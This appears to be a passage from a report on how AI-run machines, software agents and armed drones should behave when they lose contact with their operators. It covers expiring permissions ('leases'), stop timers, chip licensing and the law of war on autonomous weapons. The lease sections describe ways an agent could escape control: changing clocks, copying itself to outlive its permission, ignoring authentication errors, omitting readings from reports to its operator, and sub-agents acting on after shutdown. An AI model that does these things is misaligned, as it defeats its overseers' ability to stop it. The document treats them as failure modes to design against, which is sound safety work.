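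Reversibility affects both harms. If a person can undo an outcome when contact returns, the harm is limited to the delay and the repair work. A parked sprayer can start again tomorrow, but nobody can take back the chemical it has released. The system therefore has a strong reason to postpone an irreversible action, especially if contact is likely to return soon. Postponing also lets someone who may know more make the decision.

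The rule works better when applied to individual actions than to whole machines. A ship that has lost contact can keep avoiding collisions while it postpones unloading. This is an argument for letting a system continue with fewer permitted actions, and it answers much of Jacobsen and colleagues' objection to halts and fixed scripts. In their imagined port, the AI could still change the docking order to help a vessel in distress, within limits its designers had set. It would not be permitted to do things that could wait, such as moving dangerous cargo.

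Harms also change with time, which is the main argument for stages. A refrigerated warehouse can go without cooling for an hour, but not for two days. Designers can estimate when the harm of halting will exceed the risk of continuing, and schedule the system to change its behaviour then. How long each stage should last is closely related to how long permission should last without renewal.

Designers will often have to guess the numbers, but they only need to know which side of the threshold p falls on. For the sprayer and the ventilator, the answer is clear even if the figures are wrong by a factor of ten. A more serious weakness is that contact may fail in exactly the bad cases, as in the off-switch example, so designers should estimate p for the times when the link is down, not for an average day.

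When halting and continuing could both do grave and irreversible harm, no default is good enough, and the owner should arrange for someone to be close enough to take over before starting the system. Hospitals do this with ventilators by keeping a nurse nearby who can ventilate the patient by hand.

Whatever the designers choose, they should settle it before release and store it where the agent can't change it. An agent that worked out H and U for itself after losing contact could favour whatever let it finish its task, and nobody could correct its errors.

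### The pumping station misses its window

The pumping station received its last valid message at 09:00 yesterday, and this morning's satellite window passed without another. If the designers set the timeout at 25 hours, the station enters its default behaviour at 10:00 today. The operator's staff have also noticed that the daily report is missing and can send a technician, who should arrive in the afternoon.

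The station shouldn't treat all its actions alike:

| Action | Harm of a needless halt | Harm of continuing wrongly | Default after 25 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pumping between fixed water levels | Taps run dry once the storage tank is empty | Contaminated water reaches the town | Continue, unless a local sensor detects a problem |
| Working around a new fault | One pump stays off until the technician arrives | A pipe bursts | Stop |
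| Changing the water-level limits | Slightly less efficient pumping | The tank overflows | Stop |

Routine pumping is the difficult case. Suppose a day of dry taps counts as 20 units of harm and a day of contaminated water as 1,000. The station should then halt only if the chance of contamination exceeds 20/1,020, or about 2%. If the water upstream becomes contaminated once every five years, the chance on any given day is about 0.05%, so the station should keep pumping. Halting does less harm while the tank is full, but it still uses up the reserve for a fire. If that loss counts as 1, the threshold falls to about 0.1%, which is still above the ordinary risk.

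A flood would change the answer, because it can wash sewage into the river and knock out the satellite terminal on the same night. If one flood in ten contaminates the water, p is 10%, well above either threshold. So the station should stop pumping if it has lost contact and its river gauge shows a flood. If the tank holds enough water for 20 hours, the technician can test the river before the taps run dry.

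A second missed window would be more worrying than the first, because by then 49 hours will have passed since the last message and a technician should have visited. If nobody has, the trouble may extend beyond the terminal, and the town may be unable to send anyone. The station could slow its pumps to the minimum that the town needs, so that the tank's reserve would last longer if they later had to stop. When its permission lapses, it should shut down, closing the valves in a sequence that doesn't damage the pipes.

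If the satellite link comes back first, the station should act on any stop order before it sends its log. It should then stay in its restricted mode until the operator restores the other permissions.

These answers depend on what the pumps are for. If the same pumps kept a basin from overflowing into a village, stopping them needlessly could drown people, while running them needlessly for an hour would waste some electricity. In that case, the station should keep pumping throughout a flood, with or without contact, and the operator should give someone in the village a key to the pump house.

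## How long should permission last without renewal?

If nobody can reach an AI-run pumping station by message or by road, it keeps running until its permission lapses. Its owner has to decide beforehand how long that permission lasts. If it lasts only a short time, one storm may cut off a town's water, but a longer period may leave contaminated water flowing for days.

### Where leases come from

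Computer scientists developed leases to handle computers that stop responding. *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) describes workstations that fetch files from a shared server and keep local copies to save time. A copy goes out of date when someone changes the original. If the server had to get approval from every workstation with a copy before allowing a change, a single crashed workstation would block changes indefinitely.

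Their solution is to put a time limit on the promise. When the server sends a file, it grants a lease of perhaps ten seconds, during which the workstation can use its copy without checking with the server. To use the file for longer, the workstation requests a renewal, and the server sends the new version if the file has changed. If someone wants to change the file during the lease, the server asks the workstation for approval. If the workstation doesn't answer, the change is delayed only until the lease expires.

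Permission can expire without a message because the machine and its owner both had the end time before they lost contact. The owner can therefore tell from a clock when a silent machine should have stopped.

Short leases add little load on a good network. Gray and Cheriton calculated from measured file use that with ten-second leases, the server's total load would be within 5% of its load with leases that never expire. On a poor link, how often the machine misses renewal messages matters more than how many are sent.

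### Timers that restore contact

Spacecraft use a similar timer for a different purpose. If no command arrives for a set time, a command-loss timer runs out and the spacecraft tries to restore contact. Morgan (2011), in *Resolving the Difficulties Encountered by JPL Interplanetary Robotic Spacecraft in Flight*, lists possible causes of the silence, including a failed antenna on the ground, a spacecraft pointing the wrong way and a faulty sequence of commands. The spacecraft can't distinguish between these causes. According to the encyclopedia article *Command-loss timer*, it responds as if its own receiver has failed and may switch to backup radio equipment. Morgan writes that the response typically repeats in an endless loop.

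It makes sense for a probe near Saturn to keep trying to restore contact forever, because nobody can repair it and it endangers nobody. Galaxy 15's 21-day timer also started when contact was lost, but it switched off the satellite's communications equipment. A machine can have one timer for restoring contact and another for shutting down, provided that the first runs out sooner. The pumping station could try a spare antenna after 25 hours without contact and shut down after 72. If the order were reversed, it would shut down before trying the spare.

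The two timers should also reset on different messages. Any valid command shows that the receiver works, so it can reset a command-loss timer. Only a message that explicitly grants more time should renew a lease. Otherwise an engineer who asked for a battery reading would also give the machine three more days of permission.

### Surviving an outage means delaying a stop

Let L be the length of the lease, counted from when the operator sends a renewal. Let ε be the most that the machine's clock can fall behind during that time, and S the time the machine needs to reach a safe state. In the worst case, the link fails just after a renewal gets through, and a moment later the operator decides to stop the machine. The machine runs until its lease expires by its own slow clock, and then shuts down. So with a dead link,

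stop delay ≤ L + ε + S.

The length of the lease also determines which outages the machine can work through. Suppose a lease lasts L hours and the operator renews it every R hours. An outage that begins just after a renewal can last almost L hours before the machine halts, but one that begins just before the next renewal is due can last only about L − R hours. If R is small, the machine can work through almost any outage shorter than L.

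A machine can keep working through an outage until its lease expires, but nobody can stop it remotely during that time. Adding a day to the lease adds a day to both periods. An owner who wants the machine to work through long outages and still be quick to stop needs something other than a lease, such as a second communication channel or a person nearby.

*Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) derives a similar bound for teams of software agents. A parent agent signs a heartbeat every ten seconds, and the tools its sub-agents use accept only requests with a heartbeat at most 30 seconds old. Rounding the timestamps to ten-second steps can add ten seconds, and clock error perhaps one, so a sub-agent loses its tools within 41 seconds after the parent stops. In a test with almost no clock error, this took 39.2 seconds. The bound has no equivalent of S, because taking away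 a sub-agent's tools doesn't close a valve it has already opened.

An owner who expects an outage can change the length of the lease. Engineers who know that the Sun will block contact with Mars for 18 days can grant a longer lease beforehand and return to a short one afterwards. Deochake suggests that a parent could sign heartbeats in advance for planned disconnections. Those heartbeats would keep the sub-agents working even if someone stopped the parent, so they amount to a longer lease.

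### One, two or three missed windows

The pumping station gets one chance a day to renew its lease, at 09:00. A lease of 24, 48 or 72 hours, plus a few minutes for the satellite to finish its pass, lapses after one, two or three missed windows. Suppose that each window fails with probability 0.05, independently of the others, and that the station restarts when contact returns. A halt after n missed windows requires a successful window followed by n failures. The expected number of halts a year is

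365 × 0.95 × 0.05ⁿ.

The factor of 0.95 is the chance that the earlier window worked, and it ensures that each outage counts only once, however long it lasts. These halts are needless because they happen whether or not anyone wants the station to stop.

| Lease | Missed windows before it lapses | Needless halts a year, independent failures | Needless halts a year, clustered failures |
|---|---|---|---|
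| 24 hours | 1 | 17 | 9.1 |
| 48 hours | 2 | 0.87 | 4.6 |
| 72 hours | 3 | 0.043 | 2.3 |

If failures are independent, lengthening the lease seems worth the longer stop delay. Each extra day adds 24 hours to the delay but makes needless halts 20 times rarer. With a 72-hour lease, the station would halt needlessly about once in 23 years.

Real failures tend to come in clusters. A storm that blocks the satellite signal on Monday may still be there on Tuesday, and a broken terminal misses every window until someone repairs it. The last column shows the results if 5% of windows still fail overall, but half of all failures are followed by another the next day. The formula then becomes 365 × 0.05 × 0.5ⁿ. A 24-hour lease lapses less often than before, because the same number of failures falls into fewer outages. But a 72-hour lease now lapses more than twice a year, about 50 times as often as in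 the first calculation. A lease would have to last nine days to make needless halts as rare as they were for the 72-hour lease in that calculation.

Deochake's simulations have a similar weakness. When 10% of heartbeats were lost at random, accepting heartbeats up to 30 seconds old instead of 10 cut wrongful refusals from 1.11% of requests to 0.15%. But a network fault lasting a minute would cause wrongful refusals under either limit. Owners should therefore look at how long past outages lasted, as well as how often messages failed.

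Someone jamming the signal can prolong contact failures indefinitely. They can make the station's 72-hour lease lapse by jamming only the satellite windows. If there is one ten-minute window each morning, this takes half an hour of jamming spread over three mornings. Extra windows at times known only to the station and its operator would make this harder.

The earlier rule for choosing between halting and continuing also helps set the lease's length. The lease should end roughly when the chance of contamination during an outage passes the station's 2% threshold. This might take a long time in ordinary weather, but in a flood it might already have happened when the first window fails. A lease's end depends only on elapsed time, so it can't respond to local danger.

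### Separate leases for separate powers

A machine's permissions can expire at different times. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes standing permissions for routine tasks that are easy to reverse and, for high-stakes work, permissions that change with the risk. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) requires every permission to have its own expiry time. The second approach is safer for a machine that may lose contact, because nobody can withdraw a standing permission once contact is lost.

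At the pumping station, permission to measure water levels might last 30 days and permission to pump 72 hours. Permission to work around new faults or change the water-level limits already ends after 25 hours under the default described earlier. Draining the storage tank can't be undone until the tank refills, so the operator could grant that power for one hour at a time and only on request. The station's power to receive a stop order and close its valves safely should never lapse.

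Permissions can also shrink gradually. A survey drone might have to stay within 20 km of its base for the first hour after losing contact, 10 km for the second and 5 km for the third. A brief outage then disrupts little of its work, and after a longer one the drone is closer to its owners if they have to fetch it. But the drone needs reliable navigation, and the shrinking boundary must leave it enough time to fly back.

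Another option is to count actions instead of hours. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes a chip with an allowance that falls by one with each operation. A crop sprayer could similarly have permission to release 200 litres. This limits the total harm directly and needs no clock, but it doesn't limit the stop delay. An unused sprayer could sit in a shed for a year and still be able to release its 200 litres. Setting both limits, and stopping at whichever comes first, avoids this.

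A time limit can also fail when software agents can copy themselves or create sub-agents. Suppose a lease allows an agent to run for 24 hours from its start, and the agent copies itself after 23 hours. If the copy gets its own 24 hours, it can run until hour 47, and a chain of such copies could run forever. A fixed expiry date avoids this because every copy inherits the same date. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture* requires a sub-agent's permission to end no later than its parent's. *Agent Credential Attestation Protocol (ACAP)* (Yakung, 2026), a draft internet standard, has the same rule.

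If a lease limits the number of actions as well as setting an expiry date, a parent agent has to divide its allowance among its copies. Otherwise, ten copies that each inherit an allowance of 100 actions could perform 1,000 in total. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) adds a limit on how many times agents can pass a permission on. This keeps the chain of delegation short, though one parent could still create many sub-agents.

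A sub-agent may also keep its permission after the reason for it has ended. In one of Deochake's tests, five agents kept making tool calls after someone shut down the agent coordinating them. With ordinary one-hour passes, they made 175 more calls in under 45 seconds and could have continued for almost an hour. When the tools required fresh heartbeats, the agents made 48 more calls in about 12 seconds and then none. Even 48 calls could do a lot of damage, so the most dangerous permissions need the most frequent renewal.

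### How a lease can fail

A lease depends on an accurate clock. If someone sets the clock back by a day every day, the lease never expires. Gray and Cheriton point out that a workstation with a slow clock may keep using a lease after it has expired on the server, while a fast clock only causes extra renewals. Small errors matter most for short leases. In Deochake's tests, a clock that ran 30 seconds behind lengthened the time before sub-agents lost their tools from 40 seconds to 70, but the same error would hardly affect a 72-hour lease.

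The stop unit should therefore have its own timer, which only counts up and cannot be set back. The timer also has to keep counting through a power cut, or an attacker could pause the lease by unplugging the machine. Petrie's chips avoid this by starting with an allowance of zero whenever they are switched on. At the pumping station, that would turn a one-second power cut into a halt of up to a day, so a small battery for the timer would be better.

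An enemy can record and delay a renewal, just like a stop order. If a renewal grants 72 hours from when it arrives, the enemy could deliver Monday's renewal on Wednesday, after the operator has decided to let the lease lapse. The machine would then run until Saturday instead of Thursday. If the 72 hours run from when the operator sent the message, delaying it doesn't extend the lease. Gray and Cheriton's leases work similarly: the workstation subtracts the message's travel time and an allowance for clock error from the term.

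Renewal can also become routine. If a server renews a lease every five minutes, it does so 288 times a day, and no person will consider each renewal. The machine's continued operation then shows only that the server is working. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes a system in which the owner grants a long-lasting permission, which the system uses to issue a short one for each run without anyone present. Each run first fetches the latest rules, so a policy change takes effect at the next run. But unless the long-lasting permission also expires, the agent could continue for years after its owner has forgotten about it.

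One remedy is to combine an automatic lease of a few minutes with a longer one that only a person can renew. People also approve things out of habit, especially if they do it every morning. The pumping station's operator could be required to enter yesterday's highest water level from the daily report before renewing. This would show that someone has opened the report, though not that the operator has thought about the risks.

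A thief who steals the renewal key can keep the machine running indefinitely. Deochake acknowledges that heartbeats don't solve this problem offline, because someone has to tell the tools to stop trusting the key. If renewing and stopping use different keys, a thief with the renewal key can't block a stop order that gets through. If no stop order arrives, the stop unit can still halt the machine on a final date that no remote message can extend. At the pumping station, a technician might have to reset the unit in person once a year, during a maintenance visit. Losing the renewal key, by contrast, would eventually halt every machine that depends on it.

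A lease is of no use if the agent can extend it by reading the key, changing the clock or editing the program that checks the expiry time. Deochake tested an agent instructed to ignore authentication errors and keep working. The agent tried, but the tools refused all ten of its requests because they checked the heartbeats themselves. The test was small, but it shows why the check should run outside the agent.

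An agent may influence the person who renews its permission. If it writes the daily report, it can leave out whatever might make the operator hesitate, so some of the readings should come directly from the sensors. An agent that can tell when its permission ends also has a reason to hurry. One that dispenses chemicals, for example, might release its whole supply in the last hour because it won't be able to later. Limiting how fast the agent can act prevents this better than hiding the expiry time, which a capable agent could probably guess from earlier renewals.

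### Licences that expire inside AI chips

Several researchers have proposed building leases into the chips that train and run AI models. Under offline licensing, as *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes it, a chip has a licence, a meter that tracks how much it is used, and a throttle that slows or stops it when the licence runs out. The main targets are stolen or smuggled chips, so the likely attacker is whoever has the chip, whereas the pumping station's owner wants the lease to work.

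Petrie chose expiring permission because an "off" signal can't reliably reach a shielded, disconnected chip in an unknown place. The design spreads thousands of small circuits across each chip, each controlling an essential part of the chip's work. Every circuit generates a random number, and the licensing authority signs a licence for that number alone. Nobody can reuse an old licence, because the next number will be different. To run the chip without permission, a thief would have to disable most of the circuits without damaging the parts around them. Petrie estimates that 10,000 such circuits would take up about 0.5% of the area of an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.

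The same trade-off applies to these chips. Petrie recommends licences that last for days, so that operators have time to restore a broken connection, but a smuggler could also use a chip for that long if it stayed switched on. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that operators of isolated computers could carry licences in on a storage drive. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes always allowing a basic set of safe actions, which would reduce the effect of expiry.

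A simpler form of chip licensing might be possible sooner. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, estimated that existing chips with certain security features could support it within a year through a firmware update. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) supports measures of this kind to reduce the number of smuggled chips that work, but says they are not meant to provide perfect security or replace export controls.

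The hardware version would also be slow to deploy, because new chips take years to design and manufacture, and longer to replace those already in use. Petrie also warns that faulty circuits could block legitimate users, and that operators of isolated data centres may suspect a leak because roughly 10 kilobytes of random numbers leave the chip. If an attacker destroyed every copy of the signing keys, the chips would stop working permanently. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) presents offline licensing as a pause button for governments, but it depends on an authority that everyone trusts to control renewals, and governments that distrust each other may never agree on one.

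US lawmakers are considering a weaker measure than licences that expire. The Chip Security Act, which Congress may add to this year's defence bill, would require ways to verify where advanced chips are. CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for location checks, says the software it supports could not disable a chip. The Semiconductor Industry Association called even these requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", while Representative Bill Foster said Nvidia's staff had privately told him the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

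## Can limits set in advance replace a stop order for a jammed weapon?

Limits on time, area and targets can replace a stop order if a jammed weapon is only finishing an attack on something that a person chose. They are a poor replacement if it searches for hours and chooses its own targets, especially near civilians. An armed drone can kill someone within seconds of losing contact, and nobody can walk up to it and switch it off, as a technician can with a pumping station whose lease is too long. Its owners therefore have to decide before launch what it may do without them.

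### Why armed forces want weapons that need no link

Pilots of small attack drones in Ukraine usually steer by live video until impact. The link tends to fail near the end, because hills and buildings block the signal as the drone descends and because defenders put jammers on the vehicles it attacks. A drone that still needs its pilot when the link fails will miss.

Developers on both sides have responded by letting the drone fly the last stretch alone. Roughly, it works like this:

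1. The pilot flies the drone towards the target and marks an object on the screen.
2. The drone's computer stores an image of that object and looks for the best match in each new video frame.
3. It steers towards the match and updates the stored image as the object grows larger.
4. If the link fails, it keeps steering by its own camera until it hits the object or loses sight of it.

Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones hitting their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. A unit would then need an average of one or two drones per hit instead of five to ten. These estimates come from a war, not a controlled trial, and units may save their better drones for easier targets. But even half the improvement would matter a great deal to an army short of drones and pilots.

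A rule that a drone must abandon its attack whenever its link fails would also let any jammer stop it, and might not protect civilians. If 80 or 90 of every 100 drones miss, their explosives land in places nobody chose. A drone that finishes its dive at the tank its pilot marked may well be safer for people nearby than one that loses its signal and drifts.

DARPA, the US military's research agency, went further in a programme called CODE (Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment). In tests in Arizona that the agency announced in 2019, a group of drones shared out tasks and reacted to unexpected threats under a human mission commander. When communications degraded or failed, the drones kept following the commander's plan without live direction. This is good evidence that a group of drones can carry on with a plan. But because a test range has no refugees or ambulances on it, the tests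 are not evidence that the group would choose lawful targets.

Armies can also get around jamming without autonomy. Both sides in Ukraine fly drones that unreel an optical fibre behind them. Radio jammers don't affect the fibre, so the pilot can call off the attack until the last moment. The fibre adds weight, can snag or break, and limits the drone's range to the length of the spool, but within that range an army can often have both the accuracy and the stop order.

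### What the Kargu-2 and the V2U are known to have done

Onboard guidance of the kind Bondar describes finishes an attack that a person began. There is much less public evidence that weapons have chosen their own targets after losing contact, and it comes mainly from two cases.

The Kargu-2 is a small exploding quadcopter made by the Turkish company STM. In March 2021, a United Nations panel of experts on Libya reported that forces allied with the government in Tripoli had used such weapons the year before against the retreating troops of the commander Khalifa Haftar. The panel said the weapons' programming let them attack without a data connection to an operator, a capability it called "fire, forget and find". Few people dispute that the Kargu-2 was in Libya, but it remains unclear whether any attacked without an operator's choice, and whether anyone died as a result, because the panel didn't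 describe any strike in enough detail. STM denied that the drone selects its own targets and said an operator has to do so.

The V2U is a Russian attack drone. Ukraine's military intelligence service took captured examples apart and reported in June 2025 that the drone could use AI to search for and select targets. The service found a small but powerful Nvidia computer on board and concluded that the drone probably navigates by comparing its camera images with stored ones. The hardware is well documented, but its ability to run such software doesn't prove that Russian units let the drone choose targets, and the account comes from their opponent in the war. To establish whether a drone chose its own target, investigators would need its software, its settings for that flight, or a log of the attack.

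Later accounts do little to settle the matter. Løvold, in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (November 2026), quoted the head of the campaign Stop Killer Robots as saying that autonomous weapons technology was already in use on the battlefield. That is probably true, but autonomous weapons technology can mean anything from camera guidance in the last few seconds to a free search for targets.

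The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, describes more cautious practice in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). It says armed forces typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where no civilians are present. A person supervises almost all of these weapons in real time and can intervene. The ICRC worries that armed forces are loosening these constraints. Jamming adds to the pressure to loosen them because it removes real-time supervision first.

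### "Nobody can recall a shell either"

Defenders of autonomous weapons point out that armies have always used weapons that nobody can call back. No order can stop a shell once it has been fired, and the law of war has never required that one could. The gunners decide beforehand where the shell will land and whether that is acceptable. By this argument, a jammed drone with preset limits on time, area and targets is just a slower and more accurate shell, and it would be odd to require a stop order only for the drone.

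The argument is partly wrong about existing weapons. Many heavy torpedoes trail a wire so that the submarine's crew can steer them after launch. Newer versions of the US Tomahawk cruise missile can receive a new target in flight. Navies have often paid for this kind of control when a weapon travels long enough that the crew might change their minds.

Limits set in advance are enough for a shell, because it lands about a minute after firing, on a place that someone chose, before much there can change. Other weapons vary widely on these points. Paul Scharre, the former Pentagon official who commented on the lost Shadow drone, compares two weapons that home in on enemy radars. The US HARM missile stays in the air for less than five minutes, while Israel's Harpy drone can circle for about two and a half hours, waiting for a radar to switch on.

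| Weapon | Time from the last human decision to the strike | How the object hit is chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Shell fired 20 km | About a minute | Gunners choose the place |
| Drone locked on to a tank before the link failed | Seconds | The pilot chooses the tank |
| HARM missile | Under five minutes | The crew usually fire at a radar they know of |
| Harpy drone | Up to about two and a half hours | The drone finds a radar of a listed type |
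| Land mine | Possibly years | Anyone or anything heavy enough sets it off |

The time between the last human decision and the strike matters because the scene can change. Suppose an event that would make a person call off an attack, such as an ambulance stopping beside a military truck, happens at a town crossroads about once every two hours. If these events come at random, the chance that at least one has happened within t hours of the last human decision is 1 − e^(−t/2), or about 0.3% after 20 seconds, 4% after five minutes and 63% after two hours. Some of these events will be over by the time of the strike, but many, such as soldiers abandoning the truck, won't be.

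A weapon that selects its own targets can also misidentify them. Suppose it mistakes one civilian vehicle in 1,000 for a military one, and 30 civilian vehicles an hour pass through its search area. If no real target turns up first, the chance that it attacks a civilian vehicle is about 6% over two hours and 51% over a day. The same recognition software is therefore fairly safe with a two-hour limit and dangerous with a one-day limit. A drone already diving at a tank its pilot marked has little chance to make this mistake, because it passes almost no other vehicles.

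A drone's small battery often acts as an unplanned time limit. But drones in Ukraine also land beside roads and wait for vehicles, which uses far less power than flying. If such a drone could choose its own targets, it would behave much like a mine.

Limits on area and target type cannot account for some changes, such as a ceasefire. If a drone with a two-hour time limit takes off ten minutes before a ceasefire, it can keep attacking for 110 minutes after the ceasefire begins. The tanks it finds still match the permitted target type and are inside the permitted area, so only a stop order or a shorter time limit would save their crews.

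### What the Red Cross would allow

The ICRC defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without human intervention. Its sensors trigger the strike when something matches a general profile, such as the shape or heat pattern of a type of vehicle. Autonomous navigation and "locking on" to a target set in advance don't count by themselves, so a drone that finishes its pilot's attack falls outside the definition. The evidence of military value is strongest for these drones, but the dispute is about drones that search for their own targets.

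Under the law of war, people who plan or carry out an attack must do everything feasible to check that the target is military. They must not attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. They must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. Someone who launches a weapon that searches for its own targets doesn't know what it will strike, or exactly where and when. The ICRC concludes that this person must judge in advance every strike the weapon might make, over the whole area and period of its use, and allow for foreseeable changes.

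That may be manageable for a weapon that hunts one type of military submarine by its sound, but it is much harder for one that hunts trucks. A civilian truck that soldiers have borrowed is a military target while it carries them to the front, and usually stops being one when they hand it back. A similar truck nearby may be full of people fleeing. Peter Maurer, a former president of the ICRC, gave the example of a weapon that mistakes civilian buses for troop transports and strikes buses over a wide area while its user cannot intervene.

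The ICRC argues that instructions issued before an attack are not enough, because the duty to cancel continues after launch. A mechanism that switches the weapon off is not necessarily enough either, since a different weapon might have avoided the harm. The law may require a commander to choose a weapon that lets a person intervene, if that is feasible. On this reading, a unit that has fibre-optic drones available can't use jamming as an excuse for an attack it can't stop.

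Yet the ICRC doesn't ask for a live link in every case. It wants new treaty rules that would ban autonomous weapons that target people or whose behaviour their users can't predict. The rest could attack only objects that are military by nature, such as radars and tanks, in places without civilians. The rules would also limit how long they operate, over what area, and how many times they strike. A person should be able to supervise and deactivate them as far as feasible, and where that isn't feasible, they need an effective mechanism to destroy or neutralise themselves. A radar-hunting drone over an empty sea could probably meet these conditions without a link.

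Defenders of autonomy put more weight on the word "feasible". The legal scholar Michael Schmitt and the military lawyer Jeffrey Thurnher argued in 2013 that autonomous weapons are not unlawful in themselves, and that their legality depends on how and where people use them. They could add that if enemy jamming makes it impossible to cancel an attack, the attacker has not neglected any feasible step. This is a fair reply for a commander surprised by jamming, but a weak one for a commander who expected it, as nearly all do in a modern war.

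The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that a machine might eventually follow the law better than frightened soldiers do, because it has no need to shoot first to protect itself. It could also carry its own rule for stopping, such as breaking off whenever its camera detects a child or a medical emblem. Such a rule would be worth having and needs no communications link, but it relies on the same sensors used to choose the target. If the drone has mistaken a bus for a troop carrier, it is likely to miss the children inside. A person with another source of information, such as a phone call from the town, may catch an error that the drone can't.

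### One hour in 1907, thirty days in 1996

States have dealt before with weapons they could not recall, such as mines. The ICRC regards a mine that its victim sets off as a rudimentary autonomous weapon, because a sensor triggers it without a human decision at the time.

Under the 1907 Hague Convention on submarine mines, states may lay unanchored contact mines only if the mines become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them ceases to control them. Anchored mines must become harmless as soon as they break loose, and torpedoes must become harmless once they have missed their mark. The convention therefore contradicts part of the argument from unrecallable weapons, since it allowed torpedoes that nobody could call back but did not allow them to stay dangerous after a miss.

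The one-hour limit for unanchored mines starts when the minelayer no longer controls them, just as a timeout starts when a machine loses contact. It applies whether the minelayer was sunk, was chased away or just lost sight of the mines. The rule was hard to enforce, and drifting mines still sank ships in both world wars.

Amended Protocol II, adopted in 1996 as part of the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, sets reliability limits for anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery. No more than 10% of activated mines may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine must also have a backup that makes it stop working, such as an essential battery that runs out. With both mechanisms, no more than one in 1,000 activated mines may still work as a mine after 120 days. If 10% fail to destroy themselves, the backup may therefore fail in at most 1% of those.

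The periods are far too long for a drone that can cross a city in a few minutes, but the structure is useful because it sets a maximum time, the share of weapons that may exceed it, and a backup that works differently from the main mechanism. An army could likewise require drones to stop searching after 20 minutes, with no more than one in 1,000 still armed after 40. A drained battery would be a sensible backup, except for a drone that can sit by a road for days.

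The mine rules are also a warning about relying on such limits. Most states decided that the rules didn't protect civilians well enough from anti-personnel mines, and in 1997 they agreed on a treaty banning these mines altogether. Even if a mine destroys itself after 30 days, a farmer can set it off before then as easily as a soldier can. But in 2025, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland announced that they would leave the treaty, citing the threat from Russia. The United States and Russia never joined.

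### Limits that could do a stop order's work

A jammed weapon should have two timers, one running from launch and the other from the last valid message. A drone might have to end its mission 30 minutes after take-off or three minutes after losing contact, whichever comes first. The three minutes give the drone time to finish its final approach to a target that someone has already chosen. The timers should be in the stop unit, which should also control the fuze.

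An area limit is less reliable under jamming, because an enemy who jams the command link will often jam satellite navigation too. The drone may then be unable to receive a stop order or determine its position accurately. Suppose it navigates by camera and motion sensors instead, and its position error grows to 2% of the distance flown. After 50 km it could be a kilometre off. To guarantee that it stays inside a square of 5 by 5 km, it would have to keep a kilometre away from every edge, which leaves 9 of the 25 square kilometres. If its error grows beyond that margin, it should stop searching.

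A swarm has to divide a limit on strikes among its drones, as self-copying software agents must with an allowance of actions. For a task that requires two hits, only two of 20 drones could carry permission to strike, and the mission would fail if the enemy shot down those two.

When the limits run out, an armed drone has no perfectly safe option. If it explodes in the air, fragments can hit people below. If it disarms itself and lands, someone may pick it up, and an enemy can study it. Over a field, disarming and then crashing is probably best. Over a town, flying to an empty place first may do less harm, as long as the fuze is already safe.

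The weapon should also keep its receiver on for a stop order, because jamming that blocks steering may not block the order. Suppose steering needs 20,000 bits a second and a stop order can use 100. A transmitter of the same power can then put 200 times as much energy into each bit of the stop order. A jammer just strong enough to block steering would have to be 200 times stronger, or about 14 times closer, to block the stop order too. At 100 bits a second, a 512-bit signature takes about five seconds to send, which is too slow for a drone in its final dive but quick enough for one an hour into a search. The sender wouldn't have the drone's video, but doesn't need it to know about a ceasefire or a refugee convoy.

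The most useful limit lets a weapon that has lost contact complete an attack on a target a person has already selected, but not select a new one. This keeps most of the advantage that Bondar measured in Ukraine and prevents the long, unsupervised search that worries the ICRC. The main drawback is that a drone jammed before its pilot has found a target must go home or end its flight. The US military had almost exactly this limit for more than ten years.

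### How US policy changed

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), better known as Directive 3000.09, set a rule for semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets an operator has selected. Designers of such weapons for uncrewed platforms had to ensure that if communications degraded or failed, the weapon would not select and attack any target that an authorised person had not already selected.

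This was a condition for ordinary approval. A weapon that didn't meet it could still go ahead if three senior officials approved it before development and again before fielding. In urgent cases, the deputy secretary could waive most of their review.

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) replaced the 2012 directive and, as reproduced in the policy database AGORA, omits the sentence on lost communications. It requires a weapon to complete its attacks within a period, an area and other limits that match what its commander and operator intended. If the weapon can't, it must end the attack or get further input from an operator before continuing. The 2012 directive had a similar requirement for time but didn't mention area.

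A jammed weapon can't get further input, so it has to end the attack once it reaches its limits. Until then, losing contact has no special effect under the 2023 text. The limits are also only as tight as the commander intends. A weapon can stay within them while searching 100 square kilometres for six hours, if that is what the commander intended.

The definitions partly make up for the missing sentence. A semi-autonomous weapon is one intended to attack only targets that an operator has selected, so a drone designed to pick new targets when its link fails would count as autonomous and would normally need the senior review. An operator can select a particular formation of tanks, but not a class of targets such as "any tank of this model". Missiles that find their target after launch still count as semi-autonomous if the crew's procedures maximize the chance that the seeker will see only the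 chosen target when it switches on.

But a definition based on intended use is weaker than a design rule about what must happen when something fails. The 2012 sentence required engineers to plan specifically for a lost link. In 2023, the Department of Defense listed jamming and degraded communications among the causes of failure, and told designers to minimise the probability and consequences of failures. It said this meant reducing unintended attacks to acceptable levels while still achieving the mission, not avoiding all risk "by never engaging targets".

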